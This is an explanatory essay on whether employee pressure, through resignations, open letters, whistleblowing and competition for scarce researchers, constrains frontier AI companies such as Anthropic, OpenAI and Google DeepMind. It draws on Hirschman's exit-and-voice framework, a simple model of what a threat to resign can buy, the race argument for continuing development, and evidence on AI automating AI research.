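# Employee pressure as a check on AI companies: resignations, open letters, whistleblowing and the competition for safety-minded researchers

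## What employee pressure is and why AI companies might heed it

Employee pressure, in the AI industry, means attempts by the people who build AI systems to change how their employer develops, tests, sells or releases them. It includes objections in meetings, internal petitions, open letters, disclosures to the press or to governments, refusals to work on a project, and resignations. It matters most at frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which train the most capable general AI models. These companies depend on a small number of specialists, many of whom say publicly that the technology could do catastrophic harm. The companies therefore have a reason to keep these specialists content, and to be cautious if the specialists want caution. Informed people disagree about whether companies actually behave more carefully as a result.

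### A small and expensive workforce

Most people at a frontier AI company do not train models. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, including sales, legal and administrative staff and engineers who keep products running, according to Cameron (2026) in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. Only a small group can lead pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data on thousands of specialised chips. In 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on the Chinese job market, a headhunter estimates that about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pre-training. A recruiter at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, told the same reporters that the company's list of core researchers to pursue in 2024 had a few hundred names.

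These estimates come from recruiters and cover only one country, but American recruiters seem to have a similar view. According to IT之家's *硅谷AI抢人大战，光砸钱已经不够用了* (2026), a Chinese account of Business Insider's reporting, Matt Ward, head of recruiting at the coding-tool company Cursor, assumes that 50 people in the world can do a given job well, then sets out to find them.

The skill is scarce partly because people can only learn to manage a very large training run with access to a very large number of chips, which few employers have. A recruiter cited in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) counts only about a dozen Chinese companies that can still sustain heavy spending on pre-training. The small number of such employers makes these researchers hard to replace, but it also limits where else they can do the same work.

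Companies pay researchers so much because mistakes cost more than salaries. One complete experiment on a large model can use computing power worth tens of millions of yuan, sometimes more than 100 million (about $14 million), and according to 华尔街见闻, a wrong choice of method wastes far more than several researchers earn in a year. Researchers also know what the trade calls the recipe, which includes how large to make the model, how to mix the data, which training route to take, and which attempts failed. When someone who knows the recipe joins a rival, the rival gains that knowledge and the old employer loses its advantage. Replacement cost, meaning everything a company loses when an employee leaves, therefore includes delay and lost know-how as well as the cost of hiring.

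宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, concludes that companies base their bids far more on what they would lose if a competitor hired the person than on what the person produces. This could explain the offers of up to $100 million that Meta reportedly made to researchers in 2025, though a Meta spokesman denied that anyone received a signing bonus of that size.

A researcher with several enormous pay offers may choose among them by the mission and the team, as IT之家 notes. If enough researchers do this, and if the mission they care about includes safety, a reputation for recklessness makes it harder for a company to hire. Most of the case for expecting employee pressure to work depends on those two conditions.

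### Capability researchers and safety researchers

People in the field commonly divide technical staff into capability researchers and safety researchers. Capability researchers try to make models more able by designing architectures, preparing data, running training, and looking for ways to get more performance from the same computing power. Safety researchers try to make models behave as their developers intend and to find out when they do not. They test models for dangerous abilities, study how networks work internally, and build safeguards against misuse.

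The division is loose. Safety researchers did much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. They wanted models that followed human intentions, but the technique also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell.

A job title also does not reveal what a person believes. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, helped lead the work on OpenAI's early large language models before leaving with colleagues to found Anthropic, which put safety at the centre of its stated mission. Lilian Weng, by contrast, once led safety work at OpenAI and, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), returned there in July 2026 to run research on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems.

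The useful category is therefore the safety-minded researcher, meaning a technical employee, on a safety team or not, who would give up pay, status or speed of progress to reduce the risk of serious harm from AI. How much pressure these employees can exert depends on their role. A company that loses a safety researcher may suffer bad publicity and know less about its models' faults, but still finish its next model on time. Its schedule may slip if the person leading a training run resigns. A company with a large safety team and an indifferent training team could therefore face less pressure than one with no safety team and a worried training team.

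### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard vocabulary for this subject in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He asked how customers, members and citizens respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. Managers can easily see people leaving but must guess why. People who object tell managers what is wrong, but objecting takes effort, and managers can ignore it. Loyalty, in his scheme, is the attachment that keeps people in an organisation longer than they would otherwise stay, which gives voice time to work.

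Exit and voice reinforce each other up to a point, since an objection carries more weight when the person making it could plausibly leave. But Hirschman also saw that easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first. His starting example was the Nigerian railway, which performed badly despite competition from trucks. The shippers who would have complained most forcefully had switched to trucks, and public money let the railway absorb the lost revenue.

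An AI company could follow the same path. If its most worried researchers leave for a rival or a nonprofit, and investors keep funding their replacements, the remaining staff object less, and managers may mistake the quiet for agreement.

Employees who stay and object can lose influence. Hirschman discussed officials in the Johnson administration who opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues came to see them as the resident doubters, and listened to their objections but discounted them as predictable. A safety team can end up in the same position.

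*Taking voice seriously*, a later political science article, argues that leaders respond to discontent when members can leave easily or cannot leave at all, and respond less when leaving is possible but difficult. The argument is about politics and public services, so it applies to companies only by analogy, but the analogy may fit the AI industry, where researchers have plenty of job offers and a great deal to lose by accepting them.

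Employees often combine exit and voice by resigning publicly. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic did so within one week in February 2026. In a piece discussing Jacob Coxon's resignation, the site The State of AI suggested that a company that seeks out staff worried about human extinction should expect some of them to act on that worry occasionally. A public resignation may attract more attention than any internal memo, but an employee can do it only once and is then no longer in the meetings where the company makes decisions.

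### Pay in shares

Leaving an AI company is expensive largely because these companies pay employees in equity (shares in the company or rights to them) as well as salary. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price the company sets when it grants the option. A restricted stock unit is a promise to deliver a share once the employee has met certain conditions, usually working at the company for a set period.

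Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, selling shares to the public at $83. Cameron reports that its employees' options allowed them to buy shares at an average of $2.91, so an average option was worth about $80 before tax. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) puts the average at $43.9 million per employee, counting roughly 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion restricted stock units. That average does not subtract tax or the cost of buying the optioned shares, and it hides the gap between early and recent hires.

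Employees earn these rights gradually, often over four years, on a schedule called vesting. Suppose a researcher receives 4,800 restricted stock units that vest at 100 a month, and resigns after eighteen months. The researcher keeps 1,800 and normally loses the other 3,000, worth $249,000 at Anthropic's listing price.

Because a private company's shares do not trade on an exchange, employees usually have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale to investors, before they can sell some of their vested shares. According to the company-data firm Sacra, Anthropic launched one in February 2026 for $5 billion to $6 billion of shares, open to current and former employees. After a stock market listing, a lock-up normally bars insiders from selling some or all of their shares for a set period. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) describes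 how Anthropic's filing staggered the earliest dates on which holders could resell restricted stock. 宁明亮Seerning points out that until an outsider pays for the shares, an employee's fortune is an estimate that depends on what the next investors think the company is worth.

Many researchers are therefore in the middle zone that *taking voice seriously* identifies as the difficult one. They can leave and quickly get a job at another company, but when they leave may make a difference to them of more than several years' salary.

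### A private check

A check is something that makes a company act differently than it otherwise would. The familiar checks on business are public ones, such as legislation, regulators and courts. Employee pressure doesn't depend on these, so it can operate in a country with no AI law. It can also operate before a model's release, while the people who ran the tests are still arguing about the results.

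Employee pressure also draws on knowledge that outsiders lack. Employees may know that a test went badly, or that managers shortened it, long before anyone else could find out. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that the movement of academics and their students into AI companies could leave the rest of society without the knowledge it needs to govern the technology. As more of them move, the public depends more on what insiders are willing to disclose.

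However, nobody elects these insiders, and they answer to no one outside the company. They are highly paid and hold unusual views about technology. They push for caution only when they believe in it, and employees who wanted faster releases could use the same methods.

Employees seldom have a formal say either, though Anthropic is a partial exception. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document companies file before selling shares to the American public, provides for a special class of stock for employees other than the co-founders. This stock carries votes on certain limited matters and no economic rights. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to protect its mission. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect most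 of its directors. If that reading is right, whether the employees' role makes Anthropic safer depends on who works there at the time.

### How to tell whether pressure worked

Companies often announce safety measures and employees often complain, so an announcement that follows a complaint is weak evidence that the complaint had an effect. To judge whether it did, it helps to ask whether the company gave up something significant, whether it would have acted anyway, and whether the change lasted.

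A company that does not care about safety can still publish a statement of principles or set up an advisory committee, because neither requires much sacrifice. Delaying a release, giving up a contract or moving scarce computing power from products to safety research is better evidence of concern. Employees have leverage to the extent that they can harm the company by leaving, refusing work or speaking publicly, and a company that responds only with gestures has probably judged that harm to be small.

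The hardest of the three to establish is whether the company would have acted anyway. In 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme for classifying drone video, after its employees protested. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), workers leaked information about the project to journalists, the press reported it, and workers then signed an open letter. Staff and the media were applying pressure at the same time, so we can't observe what Google would have done under pressure from only one of them. The same report describes how several companies changed their facial recognition practices after a combination of research by nonprofits, pressure from workers and investors, and the 2020 protests against racism and police brutality. It would be a mistake to credit employees with the whole effect in such cases.

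A history of visible disputes can also understate what employees achieve. A manager who expects a revolt may never propose the plan that would have caused one, so there is no letter or resignation to count.

A concession to employees can lapse when the people who won it have moved on, or when the company no longer fears them. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites some non-academic evidence that, since Project Maven, large AI companies have taken on more military work with less resistance from their workers.

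### The main positions

Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) made an early, optimistic case that AI workers have the bargaining power to influence their employers because they are scarce and share a coherent culture. Sceptics reply that a company can replace a researcher who leaves over safety with one who worries less. They add that this will become easier if companies automate AI research, which Mowshowitz takes to be Anthropic's core business plan. Others think employee pressure is strong but often favours speed. They point to November 2023, when most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had dismissed. Another worry is sorting, in which like-minded employees move to the same company. This could make one firm more careful while leaving its rivals with fewer people who object. Those who fear mission drift,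 the gradual replacement of a founding purpose by aims such as growth, believe that the check once worked and is fading. They can cite Amodei's reported warning to staff, relayed by 新智元, that more and more people come for the money and not the mission. Others doubt that the staff of any single company can slow a race, and would have employees press instead for pacing, a deliberate limit on the speed of frontier development across all companies at once.

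## The case that researchers can constrain their employers

*Activism by the AI Community*, a 2020 paper by the Cambridge University researcher Haydn Belfield, made the early case that AI researchers can restrain the companies they work for. It opens with a remark by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of DeepMind. Hassabis had told an interviewer in 2019 that researchers who disliked a company's aims should "vote with their feet". He said that each researcher had a lot of power because there were too few to meet demand.

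Belfield's "AI community" included academics, graduate students and campaigners as well as the staff of frontier AI companies. Many of his examples from 2013 to 2019 concerned autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets without a human decision. People who now apply his argument to catastrophic risk from general AI models are extending it.

### Experts and employees

Belfield explained the community's successes in two ways. He first treated researchers as an epistemic community, a term from international relations for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their field works and want the same policies. The nuclear scientists and strategists who helped bring about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty are a standard example. Such experts tend to persuade when an issue is prominent but uncertain, when they have access to decision-makers, and when they act early, before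 the debate has divided along political lines. Good data and greater unity than their opponents also help. Belfield thought AI researchers met most of these conditions, though he expected their influence to shrink as the subject became less new and more political.

Belfield also treated AI researchers as workers bargaining with management. Research on bargaining defines bargaining power as the ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree while avoiding costs of one's own. Belfield found that AI workers had most of what they needed for such power. Their employers' products required constant upkeep, replacements were hard to find, and the workers seemed willing to leave over matters of principle. Many of the employers also sold to the public. He noted that Google was more vulnerable to consumer opinion than Palantir, a data-analysis company that relies on a few large clients.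 By the same reasoning, a frontier company that earns most of its money from other businesses would be less vulnerable to an embarrassing resignation.

Employers had the formal advantage in bargaining because few technology workers belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements, which limited what they could say publicly even after leaving.

The two explanations support each other. Managers have reason to believe a warning because researchers are experts, and reason to act on it even if they don't believe it because researchers are scarce. Belfield left open whether this would last, since the supply of researchers might catch up with demand and a larger community might not stay united. In 2025, *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* still relied on his two factors, scarcity and a shared culture, and added that workers acting together can push AI development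 towards harm as well as away from it.

### Influence from inside

Some people who fear AI join the companies building it because they hope to make those companies safer. The careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours sets out the reasoning in its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). Safety researchers inside a company can use stronger models and more computing power than outsiders can, and they know more about what the company is planning. People who write its safety policies work alongside the staff who will have to follow them.

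One company's policy may also spread to others. In 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", which tied the development of more capable models to stronger safeguards. 80,000 Hours thinks this influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which produced similar frameworks over the following year. If so, a small group of employees changed the written policies of three companies, though a written policy puts little burden on a company until it delays something.

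*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* points out that an outside researcher has to hope somebody at the company reads the work, believes it and changes a model because of it. An employee can take the same finding straight to the people deciding whether to release the model.

The argument does not depend on sympathetic managers. *Ten people on the inside* describes a hypothetical company that is in a hurry, bad at safety and unwilling to put much effort into it. Ten of its employees are seriously worried that its AI systems will pursue aims of their own. The ten have little political capital, but they can still put safeguards in place if the company finds it easier to let them than to fire them. However, almost every useful safeguard slows somebody else's work or uses computing power that another team wants, so there may be very few that nobody minds.

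Critics of joining say the company would have hired someone else anyway. 80,000 Hours replies that a job offer is some evidence that the person is better than the next candidate, and that high salaries and fast hiring suggest the companies are short of good people. But a better employee also helps the company move faster, which strengthens the case against joining. 80,000 Hours accepts that most jobs at these companies speed up the development of dangerous systems, and considers this the main reason not to join.

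80,000 Hours also passes on a warning that new employees may come to take the risks less seriously because their colleagues do. It says employees can become part of a company's "conscience" by raising concerns and discussing them with colleagues, which is easier at a small company. But it expects that internal complaints, whistleblowing and resignations will often make no difference, and it advises against taking a job mainly to change a company's culture. Having valuable safety work to do is a better reason to join than only hoping to be a good influence.

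### Four premises

Influence from inside can work through persuasion alone. To constrain managers who remain unpersuaded, employees need leverage, and the argument that they have it rests on four premises:

1. The workers are scarce.
2. Enough of them care about safety to give something up for it.
3. They can act together.
4. Managers can foresee the loss and know which decision would cause it.

The usual objection to the claim of scarcity is that high pay attracts newcomers. Belfield anticipated this in 2020, when governments were funding more doctorates and enrolments were rising. He also found that estimates of the number of AI specialists ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000. Defenders of the scarcity claim answer that demand has grown too, and that few newcomers get to practise on very large training runs. The law firm Goodwin's *The Competition for AI's Scarcest Resource* (2026) still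 described elite talent as the scarce resource that shapes deals.

The automation of AI research is a more serious threat to this premise, and Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's stock market filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't automate. A defender can reply that as long as one step still requires humans, the few people who do it become more valuable, because everything else has to wait for them. That seems right, but it means employees' leverage is temporary and would run out just as the systems became most dangerous.

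There is good evidence that some senior staff care about safety. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and that the company had a safety team before it had a product. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 with a public warning, two people still at Anthropic confirmed parts of it (Fortune, 2026). One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work and wrote that "Jacob is correct here". Belfield cited a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers generally.

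Sceptics point out that these companies have grown. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew, and Belfield had worried that newcomers who had not spent years at the same small conferences might not share the older researchers' norms. The best reply is that the argument doesn't depend on most employees sharing those norms. If forty people are essential to the next model, what those forty believe matters, and a survey of the whole company could easily overstate or understate their commitment to safety.

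Acting together is harder. Someone who resigns bears the whole loss, while everyone shares any gain in safety, so each worried employee has a reason to wait for someone else to resign. AI researchers have sometimes overcome this problem. In April 2018, fifty of them promised to stop working with any part of KAIST, a leading South Korean university, because of its links with an arms manufacturer, and KAIST soon made clear that it would not develop autonomous weapons. That was an easier case than most, since the signatories gave up very little and asked a yes-or-no question. Researchers who agree that AI is dangerous may still disagree about matters of degree, such as how many weeks of testing a new model needs.

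Defenders reply that employees can put pressure on a company without organising. If ten out of forty separately decide to quit, the company still loses ten people.

Separate departures give little support to the fourth premise, though, because managers have to guess the reasons, as Hirschman noted, and many people who leave over safety say little about it. A company learns more from applicants, who can ask how well it staffs its safety team before accepting an offer, and can explain why if they refuse. The recruiter then has to tell a manager why the company lost someone it wanted. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's commitment to safety seemed to have attracted some leading engineers, which a rival's recruiters would notice.

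### What a threat to leave can buy

Even if all four premises hold, the threat has a limited value, and a simple model helps to show how limited. Suppose a company concedes to its staff when

n × p × R > C

where n is the number of key employees, p is the added chance that each will leave if the company refuses, R is the replacement cost of each one and C is the cost of conceding. Only the added chance counts, because people who would have left anyway give the company no reason to change its mind.

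A hypothetical company has 40 key training researchers. Refusing their request makes each one 25 percentage points more likely to leave, and each departure costs $30 million in delay, lost know-how and hiring. The company therefore expects to lose ten more of them if it refuses, at a cost of $300 million. It should agree to a safety measure costing $100 million but not to a pause costing $2 billion.

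| Hypothetical case | Expected loss | Enough for a $100 million concession? | Enough for a $2 billion pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 training researchers, each 25 points likelier to leave, $30 million each | $300 million | Yes | No |
| The same 40, all certain to leave if refused | $1.2 billion | Yes | No |
| 40 safety staff, each 25 points likelier to leave, $2 million each | $20 million | No | No |
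| The same safety staff, whose anger also makes 40 training researchers 10 points likelier to leave | $140 million | Yes | No |

With these figures, even a unanimous and fully credible threat to resign would not be enough to secure the pause. The ten expected departures would match its $2 billion cost only if each cost the company $200 million.

Safety staff whose loss does not slow training have much less leverage. If replacing one costs $2 million in recruitment and bad publicity, the same 25-point increase puts only $20 million at risk, and the company can refuse the $100 million measure. If their anger also makes the 40 training researchers about seven points more likely to leave, that is enough to win the concession in this example. Safety researchers may therefore gain more by persuading the people who train models than by threatening to resign themselves.

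The model leaves out several things. Losing ten people from one team may do far more than ten times the damage of losing one, if the team cannot function without them. A concession may have benefits that offset part of C, such as preventing an accident. It may also drive away employees who wanted to move faster, which raises C.

These sums are also small compared with the revenue of real companies. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, so $2 billion is about eleven days' sales, though it is slightly more than the company's adjusted operating profit for the whole quarter at the 11% margin he reports. A company that stopped training new models could keep selling its existing ones, so it would lose money mostly by falling behind competitors, and a long pause could cost far more than $2 billion.

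Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators, people who assess its work from within the company, but will not slow development unless the rest of the industry does. This fits the model's prediction that a company will accept the less burdensome measure and refuse the more burdensome one. We cannot tell from this whether employees influenced either decision, because a company that cared moderately about safety for its own reasons would do the same.

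### Decisions that managers never propose

Managers can estimate the cost of losing staff before they announce a decision. Suppose they are considering cutting a model's safety tests from six weeks to two. The cut would save $50 million, but they think the resulting departures could cost $300 million, so they drop the idea. Most of the staff never hear of the plan. Political scientists call this the law of anticipated reactions, and employees may have most of their influence this way.

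If managers usually guess correctly what their staff will tolerate, open disputes occur mainly when they guess wrong. An appendix to Belfield's paper describes one such mistake. It treats AI workers as veto players, people whose agreement is needed before anything can change. Belfield suggests that Google's managers and the US government thought military AI was for the two of them to decide, and were unprepared when employees objected to Project Maven. Managers who remember that dispute should be better at avoiding the next one, so a decade without open disputes could mean either that employees had become powerful or that they had given up.

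However, a veto can only preserve the status quo. In Belfield's example, the researchers were mostly not building weapons, and the government needed their consent to change that. At a frontier AI company, staff normally train a larger model as soon as they can. Employees may be able to stop managers from dropping an established safety test or taking on an unpopular customer, but they can't slow the company down with a veto, because that would require changing what it already does.

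Influence that leaves no public trace is easy to claim, so the claim needs to be testable. Internal records are the most direct test. If managers avoid decisions because of how they expect staff to react, they should sometimes say so in memos, board papers and messages, which occasionally become public through lawsuits and leaks. Former managers and recruiters can also describe plans they abandoned, although people tend to remember their own motives as better than they were.

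Researchers could also look at what happens when the threat weakens. If a company shelves a plan while a group of employees works there and revives it soon after they leave, they were probably part of the reason for the delay. Comparing companies is less reliable, because a company with many safety-minded researchers may also have founders who agree with them. A better comparison would follow two teams under the same leadership, with similar commercial opportunities but different numbers of safety-minded staff.

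Secrecy can also be a sign that managers expect employees to object. Google kept Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, secret until August 2018, and employees protested when they learned of it. Companies have many reasons for keeping projects quiet, including competitors. But if managers hide a plan from their own trusted engineers while discussing it with outside partners, they probably do expect objections and have decided to go ahead anyway.

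## The case that the check is weak or points the wrong way

Sceptics agree that the people who can train frontier models are scarce and that many of them fear the technology. But some doubt that these people will use their leverage, or that they would use it for the public's benefit. Others think the leverage achieves little without legal authority behind it. More recently, some have also questioned how long the scarcity will last.

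### The race argument

Employee pressure works as a check only if staff want something their managers don't. At a company founded by people who worry about AI, staff and managers may agree. Fortune describes a belief at Anthropic that it should build extremely powerful AI first, because no rival would act as responsibly. Jacob Coxon's account of his former colleagues suggests that people can believe this while fearing that AI will kill everyone.

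Anthropic reasons in a similar way. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark, accepts that slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively. But it warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets "the least cautious actors" catch up, and that a company pausing alone would mostly change who is in front.

For an individual employee, the argument has five premises:

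1. Somebody will soon build AI that could cause a catastrophe, whatever this company does.
2. The chance of catastrophe depends on who builds it first.
3. This company is more careful than the rivals that would overtake it.
4. If it slows down alone it will lose the lead, and there is no agreement under which everyone would slow down.
5. The employee's work does more to keep a careful company in front than to speed up the whole race.

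The employee should therefore keep building, even without much optimism. Suppose they think the chance of catastrophe is 20% if their own company wins and 30% if a rival does, and they give their company an even chance of winning. The overall risk is then 25% if the company stays in the race and 30% if it drops out. The employee can believe their work makes the world safer while still expecting a one-in-four chance of catastrophe.

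A small change to the fifth premise reverses the result, and nobody can estimate these risks precisely enough to rule that change out. If the company's presence makes every competitor hurry, and this adds six percentage points to the risk whoever wins, staying in the race means a 31% risk and the company should drop out.

The third premise is also doubtful. Staff at every frontier company can believe that theirs is the most careful, but at most one group can be right. They know their own colleagues' good intentions firsthand but know their competitors mostly by reputation.

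The fourth premise treats slowing down as all or nothing, but a company three months ahead could spend six more weeks on testing and keep its lead. Companies can also help bring about the missing agreement. Favaro and Clark write that Anthropic would expect to slow or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so too. So an employee who accepts all five premises still has good reason to demand that the company work for pacing across the industry. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the companies could simply choose to stop.

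Sceptics often combine the race argument with the claim that employees are replaceable. Someone who stops believing the argument leaves, and the company hires someone who accepts it. After a few years, staff agree with management more than they used to, even though nobody who stayed has changed their mind.

This could well happen, but the two claims are in tension. If the company can easily replace an employee, that person isn't keeping it in the lead, so the race gives them little reason to stay. Employees who are keeping it in the lead have leverage, and could demand better testing as a condition of staying. The race argument would discourage them from demanding a long pause, but not from demanding measures that take little time. The argument also depends on staff believing the third premise, so a company that uses it to recruit has to keep looking safer than its rivals, at least to its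 own employees.

### Employees as an interest group

Even if employees have leverage and use it, they may not use it for safety. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little. A few hundred sought-after researchers are such a small group, while the public, which would suffer most from a catastrophe, is an extremely large one.

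Researchers will also find it easier to organise around shared goals. Nearly everyone at a company wants good pay and valuable shares, but they may disagree about whether a model is dangerous or how long to test it. On this view, employees are more likely to use their power to protect their income, their colleagues or a popular chief executive, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Owning shares strengthens their common interest in growth. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), Anthropic's study of its own workforce suggests that technology employers should offer shares to workers.

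The objection also applies to sincere safety campaigns. If researchers forced their employer to withhold a model that could help doctors, patients would have no say in the decision and no way to vote the researchers out.

When AI company staff call for regulation, critics make the related charge that such calls serve their employers' interests. A $10 million safety audit would be a minor expense for Google but could ruin a start-up that has raised $30 million. A pause could keep the leading companies ahead. Warnings that a technology might end civilisation also advertise its power to investors. Fortune (2026) noted in June that Anthropic, then valued at almost $1 trillion, was urging an industrywide pause just as it prepared to go public. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* asked whether that call was principled or strategic.

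But a rule can benefit a leading company and still protect the public. Aviation safety rules make it harder to start an airline, but they also protect passengers. It is more useful to ask who would bear the cost of a particular rule. For example, a rule that applied only to companies spending over $1 billion on training would burden the leaders but not start-ups.

In 2024 more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies also backed SB 1047, a California safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. Some of those who issue warnings have given up their financial interest. Coxon told Axios that he left before any of his shares vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). The charge of self-interest is more persuasive against people who keep their shares and campaign for rules that their employer also wants.

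The complaint that nobody elected these employees is harder to answer. The best reply is that a leader who needs other people's cooperation is less dangerous than one who doesn't. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* argues that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, which spreads power through society. Similarly, researchers who can refuse to work on a project limit what a chief executive can do, even if they don't represent the public. However, employees can use the threat of resignation just as effectively against a cautious board as against a reckless executive.

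### Knowledge without authority

Other sceptics think insiders matter mainly for what they know. An employee who learns that a model failed a safety test can tell a manager or a journalist, but the company can ignore the manager and wait for press attention to fade. It has to act only if somebody outside the company can verify the claim and order a change.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who feared that AI's power was growing faster than people's ability to control it. In response, OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but neither response was binding.

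An outside body with good access can face a similar problem. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staff surveys, staffing data and performance results for released and unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). But Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which may be true but is something readers can't check.

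METR's findings also bore on Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, a safety commitment that sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic meets the threshold if progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to research, and if automation is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the study. Anthropic had said in its stock market filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR could publish its main conclusions but could not make Anthropic accept Cotra's reading.

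The filing itself supports the sceptics' view. American securities law requires companies to file such a document before listing their shares and makes them liable for misleading investors. That legal duty to investors helped make public something that employees would otherwise have had to leak.

These sceptics would rather put effort into reporting duties, inspections and whistleblower bills than into staff campaigns. They are probably right that legal duties are stronger, but wrong if they think employee pressure matters only when the law backs it. Google withdrew from Project Maven without any law requiring it to. Legal duties also depend on employees, because an inspector can't ask for the results of a test nobody has mentioned, and a company can more easily break a reporting rule if its staff keep quiet.

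### When models do the research

Employees have leverage only while companies need them, and during 2026 AI took over much of their work. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, hadn't written any code himself for more than two months. By May, according to Favaro and Clark, Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

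Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. A Korean summary of their study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), gives the ratio in the research organisation as 19 to one.

These figures are weaker evidence about leverage than they seem, because leading researchers were never hard to replace for their ability to type code. Measures of research work are more relevant. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI R&D work in September, which suggests that Claude was not yet leading the other 74% (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

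Favaro and Clark describe a safety research experiment in which Anthropic asked AI agents to find out whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured the gap between what the weak supervisor could do alone and what the strong model could do when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and how to score it, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Even so, safety researchers can't assume that their jobs will be automated last.

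Choosing what to do next is harder to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had made a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestions from Anthropic's best model as better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But at another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions as better only about 20% of the time.

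Estimates of how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic vary widely. METR thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica notes that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. In a March survey of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that well-informed employees who had considered the question carefully would say AI had sped up their work by closer to 1.5 times.

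Automation could also make the remaining people more powerful. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, if a fraction h of a job can't be sped up, the whole job can go at most 1/h times faster. If people must do a fifth of the research, the work can go at most five times faster, however quick the models become. The people who do that fifth would then limit how fast all the research can go.

There are signs of this at Anthropic. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues calculated that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Hiring managers had begun to value judgement and autonomy more. However, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that the study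 doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If an idle agent costs little, the person it is waiting for may not be very valuable.

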